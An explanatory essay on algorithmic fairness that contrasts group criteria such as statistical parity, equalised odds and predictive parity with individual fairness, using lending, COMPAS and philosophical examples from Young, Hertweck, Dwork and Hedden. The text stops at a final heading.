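# What Group Fairness Criteria Miss: Inequality Within Groups and Historical Injustice

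## What group fairness criteria require and the two complaints against them

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions for judging whether a decision rule treats social groups alike. Each criterion requires an average, such as the share of applicants a bank approves or the share of good borrowers it turns away, to be equal across groups such as women and men. Psychometricians were working on similar questions about educational tests as early as the 1960s. Computer scientists began studying them widely in the 2010s, as banks, employers and courts came to rely on algorithmic predictions. Critics complain, first, that an average can hide large differences within a group and, second, that equal averages may leave in place the injustice that had already made the groups unequal before the decision.

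### Decisions that rest on predictions

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the probability from the applicant's income, job and credit history, usually as a score. Using that estimate to approve or deny the loan is a prediction-based decision, and the lender typically approves everyone above a cut-off. Bail hearings can follow the same steps, with a new arrest or a missed court date in the place of default. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, add hiring, online advertising and welfare eligibility as examples, and they point out that the usual set-up leaves out a lot. For instance, the fairness literature mostly reduces a lender's choice to granting or denying a loan, although the lender could also offer a longer loan at lower interest.

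The criteria involve three variables. A is the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if not. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability of approval for a member of group a. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of its members who would repay.

- Statistical parity, or demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group. P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).
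- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). This share is the true positive rate.
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and the lender also approves the same share of each group among people who would not repay. P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). This second share is the false positive rate.
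- Predictive parity: among people who get a loan, the same share of each group repays. P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). This share is the precision of the lender's approvals.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Terminology still varies. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "error rate balance" for what is in effect equalised odds, and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists two different conditions called statistical parity.

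Mitchell and colleagues read equalised odds as suiting the applicant, who wants the same chance as anyone else who would repay, and predictive parity as suiting the lender, who sees only the prediction when deciding. Statistical parity does not use Y. People favour it where nobody can observe Y, where the records of Y are unreliable, or where they regard the difference in Y between the groups as itself unfair.

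### A lending example

Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In A, 60 would repay, and in B, 30 would. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly, which no real lender can do, approves exactly those 90 people. It then comes under pressure to equalise its approval rates and moves to 45 approvals in each group. To make as few mistakes as possible, it turns away 15 people in A who would have repaid and approves 15 people in B who will default.

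| | Approves exactly the repayers: A | Approves exactly the repayers: B | Approves 45 in each: A | Approves 45 in each: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Before the change, the lender satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity but fails statistical parity by a wide margin. After the change, it satisfies statistical parity and fails the other three. Hardt and colleagues count this against statistical parity, since a rule that forbids perfectly accurate decisions seems a strange standard of non-discrimination. Someone who thinks injustice caused B's low base rate will give that accuracy less weight.

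### Who gains and who loses inside a group

Moving to 45 approvals denies 15 people in A a loan they would have repaid. Statistical parity doesn't specify which 15. The lender could draw lots, reject the 15 poorest, or reject 15 people from the same street. All of the roughly 53 trillion ways to pick 15 people out of 60 satisfy the criterion. Whichever way the lender chooses, 15 people in A fare worse than 45 others who are no better a risk. The lender is also free to choose which 15 of the 70 people in B who would default receive a loan.

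Statistical parity does not require the lender to approve B's good borrowers. The lender could approve 45 of A's repayers and 45 of B's defaulters, refuse all 30 people in B who would repay, and still have equal approval rates. Hardt and colleagues note that something like this can happen without malice when a lender has too little data on one group to tell which of its members are likely to repay.

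Equal opportunity limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. A lender that approves 80% of the repayers in each group approves 48 of 60 in A and 24 of 30 in B. It rejects twelve creditworthy people in A and six in B, and the criterion would still be met if all six were single mothers. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article for computer scientists, raises the same worry about group measures in general, which can miss harm to individuals because they average over large and mixed populations. Some critics would therefore require decision-makers to treat similar people similarly (individual fairness), and others would measure how unequally a decision spreads its benefits over the whole population.

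### Why only 30 people in B would repay

None of the four criteria depends on what caused the base rates. Suppose B's applicants are poorer because employers kept their parents out of well-paid work, and that this is why only 30 of them would repay. The lender that approves exactly those applicants who would repay still satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity, even though B gets half as many loans as A.

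Better data would not necessarily help. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "biased data". In the first, the data misrepresent the world. Repayment records that cover only formal banks, for example, understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally, and better measurement would correct that. In the second, the data accurately record an objectionable state of affairs. If 60 and 30 are the true figures, the criteria that depend on Y use them as the baseline for fair treatment. People whom lenders discouraged from applying are not among the 200 applicants, so comparing approvals will not detect their exclusion.

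Unlike the other criteria, statistical parity does move loans towards B, but it demands the same correction whatever caused the gap. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an invented mortgage example in which 33% of experienced workers repay on time and 10% of young workers do, because older workers have steadier finances. Most people would find that gap less troubling than one that goes back to racial exclusion, yet statistical parity requires the same correction for both. The correction also leaves in place whatever made repayment hard for the 15 extra borrowers in B, who default and may damage their credit records as a result. Many who make this complaint speak of structural injustice, meaning disadvantage that institutions and social practices together impose on a group, with or without anyone's bad intent.

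### Why the criteria conflict

The lender that approves exactly the repayers can satisfy three criteria at once because it makes no mistakes. Real lenders make them, and then the criteria pull apart whenever base rates differ. Chouldechova gives an identity that ties the quantities together within any one group, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

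For group B after the move to 45 approvals, it gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.5 × 1, or 21%, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and the same (non-zero) true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the lender makes no bad loans. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores. They required scores to be accurate as probabilities within each group and to have equal averages across groups, both among people with the predicted trait and among people without it. This is possible only with perfect prediction or equal base rates, whether the scores come from human judges or software. Statistical parity also conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues show that a lender can then satisfy both only by approving repayers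 and defaulters at the same rate, which makes its predictions worthless.

These results grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the score. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. (The "positive" prediction here is high risk, which is unwelcome, whereas in lending it was approval.) Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response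 to ProPublica* and appealed to predictive parity. The figures in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* support that defence fairly well, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk label went on to reoffend.

Both sides had correct numbers, but they were measuring different things. The reoffending rate in the data was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ this much, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's. In its paper, Northpointe attributed the unequal errors to unbiased scoring of "groups that happen to have different distributions of scores". For people who make the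 complaint about history, "happen to" leaves out the main question, which is why the distributions differ. The data count arrests, which depend on whom the police watch as well as on who commits crimes.

### Detecting, constraining and defining

People put the same formula to three different uses, and an objection that sinks one use can leave another standing.

Group fairness criteria can be used to detect problems that need further investigation. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under the four-fifths rule in American employment discrimination law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. According to Bargh and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for a check equivalent to statistical parity when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer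 investigation. This check is practical because it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid or who had cheated. The lender that approves exactly the repayers would fail the four-fifths test badly, with a ratio of 50%. That failure would not show that its decisions were inaccurate, but it may correctly indicate that something happened to B before its members applied. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* defends this diagnostic role, but concedes that under the impossibility results, every imperfect system violates some measure when base rates differ.

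An engineer can also build a criterion into the decision rule as a constraint. Hardt and colleagues start from an existing score and search for the rule that satisfies equalised odds with the smallest expected loss. Their method sets different cut-offs for different groups and sometimes adds a random draw, so two people from the same group with the same score can get different decisions.

The most ambitious use of a criterion is as a definition of fairness, or part of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* places the philosopher Brian Hedden near this position. Hedden holds that an algorithm cannot be fair unless each risk score matches the actual frequency of the outcome in every group, a condition closely related to predictive parity. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as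 only suggestive of unfairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, think the literature has misdescribed the criteria by presenting them as ideals of justice in mathematical form. On their account, a theory of justice settles what each person should receive, every real system departs from this, and group criteria check whether the departures burden some groups more than others. They warn practitioners not to take a satisfied criterion as proof of fairness.

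One clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and the lender that approves 45 of B's defaulters and none of its repayers refutes statistical parity as a definition of fairness. The same case is a much weaker objection to using statistical parity to detect wrongs, since a test that misses some of them can still be worth running. When lenders are required to satisfy a criterion, both complaints become questions about the consequences, namely which people in A lose their loans and whether more than 30 people in B would repay the next time.

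## The case for comparing groups

Averages hide much, but the political philosopher Iris Marion Young defended comparing groups in *Equality of Whom?* (2001). She argued that comparing social groups shows the social causes of inequality, whereas ranking individuals by how well off they are shows only that inequality exists.

A list of the 200 loan applicants from the lending example, ordered by income, shows how far apart the top and the bottom are, but many different histories could have produced that gap. The people near the bottom may have had unrelated misfortunes, such as an illness or a failed business. If the list also shows each applicant's group, and members of B fill most of the lower half, unrelated misfortunes are an unlikely explanation. It then becomes worth asking whether past discrimination, such as employers refusing to hire their parents, contributed to the gap.

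Young wanted to find what she called structural inequality, which she defined as "the relative constraints some people encounter in their freedom and material well-being" because of their social positions, while people in other positions have more options (quoted in Nir Eyal, *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology*, 2014). She pictured this as a birdcage of social forces. People inside it may be formally free to apply for a loan or to a good school and still have little chance of success.

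An obvious objection to comparing groups is that only individuals suffer. *Social groups and normative individualism* links part of the current backlash against social justice politics to the habit of talking about groups instead of individuals. According to Eyal, Young agreed that groups matter morally only insofar as they affect individuals. Her case for comparing groups is compatible with this view because she uses the comparison mainly as evidence that helps explain why particular people have so few options.

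The same issue comes up in American constitutional law, where the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that the Equal Protection Clause protects equality of status, and that treating like cases alike is too narrow a reading of it. People start with very different amounts of advantage, so equal treatment can leave serious harms in place and sometimes make them worse. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young agrees with Fiss and argues that anyone who considers unequal status an injustice has to think about harm in terms of groups. But she objects that Fiss makes groups sound too much like natural kinds.

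Still, comparing groups doesn't fully identify the causes of inequality. *Equality*, an essay that builds on Young's work, distinguishes two ways of looking at inequality. One concentrates on gaps in people's condition, whether between individuals or between groups, and the other on the social relations that produce the gaps. By that distinction, a difference in approval rates is only a gap. An investigator can use it to decide where to look, but still has to find the social relations that produced it.

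### Same wages, different people at the bottom

Hertweck and colleagues, who see group criteria as checks on imperfect systems, give an example that illustrates Young's point. Anna, Anton and Adriana belong to group A, and Berta, Basti and Barbara belong to group B, which is marginalised. The example compares two ways of distributing the same six hourly wages among them.

| Hourly wage | First order | Second order |
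|---|---|---|
| €10 | Anna (A) | Berta (B) |
| €20 | Berta (B) | Basti (B) |
| €30 | Anton (A) | Barbara (B) |
| €40 | Basti (B) | Anna (A) |
| €50 | Adriana (A) | Anton (A) |
| €60 | Barbara (B) | Adriana (A) |

Maximin, which ranks arrangements by how the worst-off person fares, rates the two orders equally because the lowest wage is €10 in both. Leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on, but the wages match at every step, so the tie remains. The two orders also score the same on the Gini coefficient, the variance and any other measure that depends only on the six wages and not on who earns them.

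Yet in the second order everyone in group B is at the bottom. Members of B earn €20 on average and members of A €50, whereas in the first order B averages €40 and A €30. Hertweck and colleagues stipulate that the groups have roughly equal talent and motivation for the job and that the pattern is statistically significant, so they attribute it to unequal opportunities. Anyone who cares about both the worst off and injustice between groups should then prefer the first order.

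The example needs its stipulation about significance because six people could not prove much. If chance alone assigned the wages, the three members of B would land in the bottom three places one time in 20. The same pattern among six thousand people would be very hard to explain by luck. The example also doesn't settle whether the second order is itself worse. Earning €10 is no worse for Berta in the second order than it is for Anna in the first, so an individualist could say that the second order is merely better evidence of wrongdoing. Either way, measures that ignore who earns what will miss the difference between the two orders.

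### Approximate justice

Hertweck and colleagues use such cases to explain how group criteria relate to theories of distributive justice, which mostly concern individuals. An egalitarian theory says that equally deserving people should receive the same benefit, and a sufficientarian theory says that everyone should have enough. No real system fully achieves either goal, and they call it structural injustice when the shortfalls burden some groups more than others. Their use of the term is narrower than Young's because they consider only what can be seen in a decision system's data.

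Their procedure has two steps:

1. Choose a theory of how benefits should be spread among individuals, and check whether the system fulfils it perfectly. If it does, no further test is necessary.
2. If it doesn't, which is practically always the case, measure how far individuals are from the ideal, and check separately whether the deviations fall more heavily on some groups.

Both measurements are useful because variance alone can fail to reveal bias against a small group. If 100 students all deserve a B and a biased teacher gives a C to the five who belong to a minority, 95 of the 100 grades are still correct. The variance is therefore small, and the grading could pass as approximately just. Comparing the groups' average grades, a C for the minority students and a B for the rest, reveals the bias.

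A decision rule can also treat groups equally but individuals unfairly. If a bank clerk decided every loan by tossing a coin, group membership would have no influence on the result, and with enough applicants the approval rates would be about equal. Both statistical parity and equalised odds would hold. But people equally able to repay would get opposite answers for no reason. Of the 60 repayers in A and 30 in B from the lending example, the clerk would approve about 30 and 15, leaving about 45 good borrowers without a loan.

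However, the clerk would not pass every group test. Predictive parity fails because about 60% of the approved borrowers in A would repay, compared with about 30% in B. We therefore have to decide which comparison between groups matters before we can say that a coin toss is fair to groups.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that what to compare between groups depends partly on the theory of justice chosen at the start. If justice means that everyone has enough to survive, comparing average incomes can be badly misleading. Suppose survival costs €100 a week. In one group, 95 people have €101 and five have €50, for an average of €98.45. In another, 95 people have €99 and five have €200, for an average of €104.05. The second group has the higher average, but 95% of its members have too little to survive. The right comparison here is the share of each group that reaches the threshold. For someone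 who follows maximin, the right comparison might be how likely members of each group are to be among the worst-off 5% of the population.

This partly answers the complaint about inequality within groups, because a group test doesn't have to compare average benefits. But a test based on the €100 threshold still counts a person with €50 and a person with €99 as the same, and any single figure for a group will omit some information.

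The two measurements can also favour different systems. A bank might be able to reduce its total errors only by concentrating the remaining ones on B. Hertweck and colleagues regard the trade-off as a moral question that no formula can settle. One option they mention is to discard every system that fails the group test and pick the remaining one closest to the ideal. John Rawls's theory of justice has this structure because it puts fair equality of opportunity ahead of improving the position of the worst off.

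### Who has a claim to what

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) breaks the choice of a group criterion into four parts: how much each outcome is worth to the person affected, which groups to compare, which of their members have equal claims, and what a just distribution looks like. If the answer to the last question is equality, the criterion takes this form:

E(U | J = j, A = a) = E(U | J = j, A = b)

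Here U is the benefit a person gets from the decision, E is the average, and J is whatever gives people different claims to the benefit. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), a companion paper, calls J the "claim differentiator" and presents it as a new concept in political philosophy.

The standard criteria are special cases:

- Statistical parity leaves J out. Everyone has the same claim, and approval is worth the same to everyone.
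- Equal opportunity makes J the applicant's ability to repay, and compares only people who would repay.
- Predictive parity makes J the decision itself, and compares only people whom the lender has approved.

A bank that adopts equal opportunity for women and men therefore takes a moral position, knowingly or not. It assumes that a loan is worth the same to every applicant who would repay, and that it may ignore what happens to those who would default. Predictive parity looks odd from an applicant's point of view, since a claim to a loan can hardly depend on having already received one. This fits the earlier suggestion that predictive parity is mainly a lender's criterion.

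*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* requires that membership in the groups being compared at least plausibly be a direct or indirect cause of unequal outcomes. This is close to Young's reason for comparing groups. It also helps exclude arbitrary groups. Anyone who searches through enough categories will eventually find one with a low approval rate, perhaps left-handed people born in March, and there is usually no reason to think the lender has wronged them.

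### From unjust causes to statistical parity

Statistical parity requires the same correction whatever caused a gap, which seemed a weakness when the gap was between young and experienced workers. A natural reply is to require parity only where the cause is unjust. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, develop a careful version of this argument and then show that it does not hold in general.

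The argument starts from work by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues on faulty measurement. Suppose an employer wants to hire people who are good at selling but sees only CVs and test scores. If two groups are equally good at selling but the test understates one group's ability, unequal hiring rates would reflect the test's errors, and equal rates would correct for them.

Now suppose the test is accurate and one group really is worse at selling. Its members had the same potential at birth, but they had less money and took odd jobs while others did unpaid internships. People are no more responsible for the circumstances they grow up in than for a test that mismeasures them. If this lack of responsibility is why it's unfair to lose a job because of a faulty test, it seems just as unfair to lose one because of a deprived childhood. So anyone who supports equal hiring rates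 when the test is faulty should support them here too.

Hertweck and colleagues use a lending example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns that contains both problems. In the example, women have worse repayment records than men. The records may be misleading because lenders were more lenient when men paid late. Or the records may be accurate, and women may find repayment harder because they are more often single parents. In that case, the inequality behind the records may be unjust.

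The argument needs one more restriction, because not every influence on people's abilities is an injustice. With this restriction, statistical parity is required if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and the differences between them come from measurement errors or unjust circumstances. On one view, parents who read bedtime stories never create an unjust inequality, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities for which people aren't responsible, would disagree. Anyone who applies the rule therefore needs a theory of justice, because statistics can't show which inequalities are unjust.

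This rule would answer the objection about causes. The lender would have to equalise approvals if racial exclusion explained B's low base rate, but not if B's applicants were simply younger. Hertweck and colleagues call the rule "relatively simple and morally plausible", but give a counterexample to each half.

### A therapy and a flood

Suppose two groups, green and orange, have the same underlying risk of a severe congenital disorder, but exposure to pollution during pregnancy raises that risk. Discrimination has kept green mothers poor, so more of them live next to chemical factories and more of their children develop the disorder. A therapy before birth cures it but causes a migraine about once a month. Doctors can predict perfectly which children will be ill, and they treat all of those children and no others.

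Green patients get the therapy more often, so the programme violates statistical parity, even though the groups have equal potential and the difference between them is plainly unjust. Suppose the disorder would affect 20 of 1,000 green children and five of 1,000 orange children. The doctors could equalise the rates by treating 15 healthy orange children, who would get migraines for no benefit, or by leaving 15 green children ill. Nobody has reason to want either change. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this objection differs from the usual complaint that parity lowers total welfare. The accurate programme gives every person the treatment that is best for them, so no one has even a weak claim to a different decision.

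The case refutes the claim that unjust causes always require statistical parity, but it depends on the children not competing for anything, which is unusual. In hiring, an applicant whose CV is poor for unjust reasons and the person who gets the job usually both want it, so one of them will have a complaint whatever the employer does. Hertweck and colleagues accept that their example is probably peculiar, but reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a universal rule. They also point out that favourable decisions are harmful more often than people assume. A university can be too demanding for a student it admits, and a parolee who reoffends returns to prison with a worse record. Favourable decisions also harm the 15 extra borrowers in B who default.

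*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* has a more realistic medical case, in which nobody can predict perfectly. A new cancer drug cures patients but gives some of them serious side effects. An untreated patient loses 0.4 of a healthy year, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. Treatment therefore benefits a patient on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. The clinical trials underrepresented a minority, whose members are much more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them. It could equalise the treatment rates by treating more minority patients, but it would be giving them a drug that it can expect to harm them. For someone with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects, treatment raises the expected loss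 from 0.4 to 0.56 of a year. Treating fewer majority patients would also equalise the rates, but it would deny the drug to people who can expect to benefit. A better remedy would be to develop drugs that work for the minority.

Under the other half of the rule, statistical parity is required only where there is injustice or mismeasurement. Hertweck and colleagues give a counterexample involving rescue drones in a flood. Orange people mostly live in a dense city and green people mostly in sparse suburbs, because of a mild and innocent preference for neighbours of their own group. The drones save more people per flight in the city, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved makes an orange resident, say, ten times as likely to survive as a green one. No injustice produced this pattern, yet equal chances of rescue seem called for, because everyone needs rescuing equally and nobody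 should die because they chose to live in a suburb.

Hertweck and colleagues admit that their flood example is less convincing than their therapy example. Giving everyone an equal chance of rescue would save fewer lives, and they favour a compromise between equal chances and saving the most people. Another difficulty is that their reason for equal chances, that each person deserves rescue as much as any other, is about individuals. The rescue service could move towards equal group rates by favouring the green people who live in the city, without helping the people in the suburbs whose plight made the case persuasive.

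So unjust causes can be a reason for statistical parity when the people who receive the favourable decision benefit from it. But an engineer can't apply this as a rule without asking how the decision affects people. Hertweck and colleagues draw a similar lesson and suggest judging fairness measures partly by how predictions distribute benefits.

### How much the defence concedes

The therapy programme fails statistical parity even though nobody has reason to complain about it, and the coin-tossing clerk satisfies parity despite turning away half of the good borrowers. People who defend group comparison on these grounds can treat parity as only one test among several.

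A group test also doesn't have to require parity. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have proposed requiring a minimum approval rate or true positive rate for every group, which allows some groups to do better than others. Hertweck and colleagues think this suits people whose main concern is that no group suffers large shortfalls. People who think the unequal distribution of shortfalls is itself unjust will still want equality. Hertweck and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about this because it depends on what counts as structural injustice.

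The preference for groups is also partly practical. In a preprint of the paper on approximate justice, Hertweck and colleagues favour comparing groups because patterns are easier to find that way, though they note that researchers can also look for structural injustice with causal models or with tests that compare similar individuals. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* concedes that two groups with equal averages can still differ systematically in how benefits are spread among their members. Narrower groups would reduce this problem, but moral judgements about the groups become harder as their number grows.

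Hertweck and colleagues concede even more about history. They strongly agree with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh that statistical criteria leave out power structures and social dynamics, which is why they warned against taking a satisfied criterion as proof. In the wage example they could stipulate that unequal opportunities explained the pattern, but a bank's records of applications, approvals and repayments don't show whether that is the explanation.

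## The case for judging fairness person by person

People who are denied a loan often complain that someone similar got one, such as a neighbour with the same income and repayment record. Equal approval rates for their groups wouldn't answer that complaint. If decision-makers owe fairness to individuals, complaints like this one matter most. On that view, equal approval rates don't guarantee fairness, because one neighbour can still get a loan that the other is denied. Fairness doesn't always require equal rates either, because they can differ between groups when nobody has a complaint.

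In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025), Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues call a fairness standard individual if a small, fixed number of people is always enough to prove a violation. Two similar applicants who get different decisions are enough to prove that a lender treats similar people differently. But no two applicants could prove that it violates statistical parity, since decisions about everyone else might make the groups' approval rates equal.

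### Treating similar people similarly

The idea goes back to Aristotle's maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. The computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a formula:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as possible). M(x) is x's chance of each outcome under the decision rule, and D measures how far apart the chances of x and y are. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, D is the difference between their chances of approval. Mathematicians call this requirement a Lipschitz condition.

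*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates the condition with two university applicants from the same high school who have similar grades and test scores. One has a less wealthy family, which the university considers irrelevant, so the distance between them is 0.01. An admissions system trained on past decisions gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The 0.2 gap in their chances is larger than the distance between them, so the system violates the condition.

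The condition only limits how differently a decision-maker may treat people. Two applicants at a distance of 0.5 may get chances up to 50 percentage points apart, or the same chance. Many decision rules will usually comply, and the lender or advertiser can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the one that best serves its own goals. Dwork and colleagues allow it that choice, but they don't trust it to set the distances. They imagine a regulator imposing the distances or a civil rights organisation proposing them, and they want them to be public and open to revision.

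The formula uses chances instead of plain decisions because a strict cut-off can treat almost identical people differently. A lender with a cut-off at a credit score of 600, for example, approves someone at 600 and rejects someone at 599. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if applicants' features vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer. The lender could comply by letting the chance of approval rise gradually with the score. But some applicants would then lose out, by luck, to people with slightly worse records, and they could make the same complaint as the neighbour. Fleisher reports a related objection by Johnson and Jordan, that a similarity principle of this kind would forbid sharp limits such as a minimum driving age.

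### Equal rates, wrong people

Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which statistical parity holds but individuals fare badly.

In the most sinister case, a firm picks unqualified members of a minority so that they will fail, then cites the failures to justify passing over that minority in future. A careless firm could produce the same bad record by vetting majority applicants closely and choosing minority applicants at random. Dwork and colleagues mention that something like this apparently happens with job interviews, where auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates but take less care to check that the firms invite the strongest ones.

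Another case involves no bad intent. Suppose one community steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An employer that looks for talent among finance graduates will then choose the wrong members of that community, even if it hires equal shares of each group. It makes this mistake because it ignores group membership.

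In the last case, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but picks people from one group who are likely to want the product and people from the other who aren't. Nearly everyone who clicks will belong to the first group, so the advertiser can infer that anyone who clicks probably belongs to it.

These cases refute the claim that statistical parity guarantees fairness, but they are less damaging to other group criteria. The earlier lender that approved 45 of B's defaulters and none of its repayers had a true positive rate of 0% in B, so it would fail equal opportunity. The philosopher Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that in realistic cases a combination of group criteria will detect when a decision-maker picks the wrong people. He admits that one of his preferred criteria, which compares groups' average scores,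 would not detect a swap of scores between a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group. In his view, such a swap wrongs a person but does not necessarily wrong the group. An individualist can agree but reply that a standard of fairness should detect wrongs to individual people.

### Coins and rooms

Brian Hedden argues that fairness doesn't always require equal averages across groups. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he looks for a predictor that is plainly fair and asks which criteria it violates. Any criterion it violates can't be necessary for fairness.

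Suppose everyone in a population randomly receives a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could predict better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the share of coins landing heads exactly matches their labels. In room A, nine of the coins labelled 0.75 and one of those labelled 0.125 land heads. In room B, six of the coins labelled 0.6 and four of those labelled 0.4 do. The base rate is therefore 10 out of 20 in both rooms.

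| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the 11 criteria that Hedden considers, including statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It does so because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B mostly close calls, so any good predictor will make more mistakes in room B. The impossibility theorems don't explain these violations, since they concern groups with different base rates.

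The only criterion not ruled out is calibration within groups, which requires scores to match actual frequencies in every group. Hedden thinks this is intuitively compelling, because otherwise the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. But calibration does little for individuals. A predictor that ignored the labels and gave everyone in both rooms a score of 0.5 would also be calibrated, even though it would treat someone with a 0.75 coin like someone with a 0.125 coin. Hedden expects that fairness requires more than calibration.

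Calibration can even require a predictor to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, and all we knew was that every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B had a 30% chance, we would need to know which room each coin was in to calibrate the scores. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden would rather give up blindness.

### Are people like coins?

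An obvious objection is that people differ from coins in ways that matter, and Hedden lists the differences himself. Race and gender are partly social constructions with a history of oppression, and they influence both how people behave and what information a predictor has about them. The rooms have no such history and don't affect how a coin lands. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms do.

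Hedden answers that a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic. He also offers a version without coins, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts which real borrowers will default, whatever injustices lie in their past. The borrowers are then assigned at random to rooms A and B. The error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

This answer refutes the claim that every fair predictor must have equal error rates for every pair of groups, but not the narrower claim that error rates must be equal between groups whose members have unequal chances in life because of their membership. Being in a particular room has no such effect in either version. There is a reason to exclude rooms besides avoiding the counterexample, since they are not social positions and Young compared groups because social position shapes what people can do.

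To test the narrower claim, suppose the table describes 40 loan applicants, with repayment instead of heads. Group A's applicants have long credit histories, so the lender can tell good risks from bad ones fairly well. Group B's have short histories because banks turned their parents away, so their scores bunch around the middle. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, which includes nine of the ten people in A who would repay but only six of the ten in B. Its scores are calibrated and may be the best it can produce from the files it has. Still, the four people in B who would have repaid but were rejected seem to have a complaint that nobody in room B has, because past discrimination is the reason the lender knows so little about them.

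The comparison with coins also fails because a borrower's score of 0.6 partly reflects what the lender hasn't looked up. The lender could improve the prediction by asking for rent receipts, but no investigation could improve the prediction for a coin whose label already gives its true chance of landing heads.

Hedden could reply that the unfairness here lies in society's background conditions or in how the lender uses the score, not in the score itself. He distinguishes predictions from decisions and suggests that changing those conditions, or using different cut-offs for different groups, may be better than altering the predictor. That may be right, but the rejected borrowers care about the decision. Hedden's argument shows that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, but not that a lender may ignore those rates when they follow a history of exclusion. He accepts that unequal error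 rates can be evidence of unfairness.

### Every imperfect court is unfair to some group

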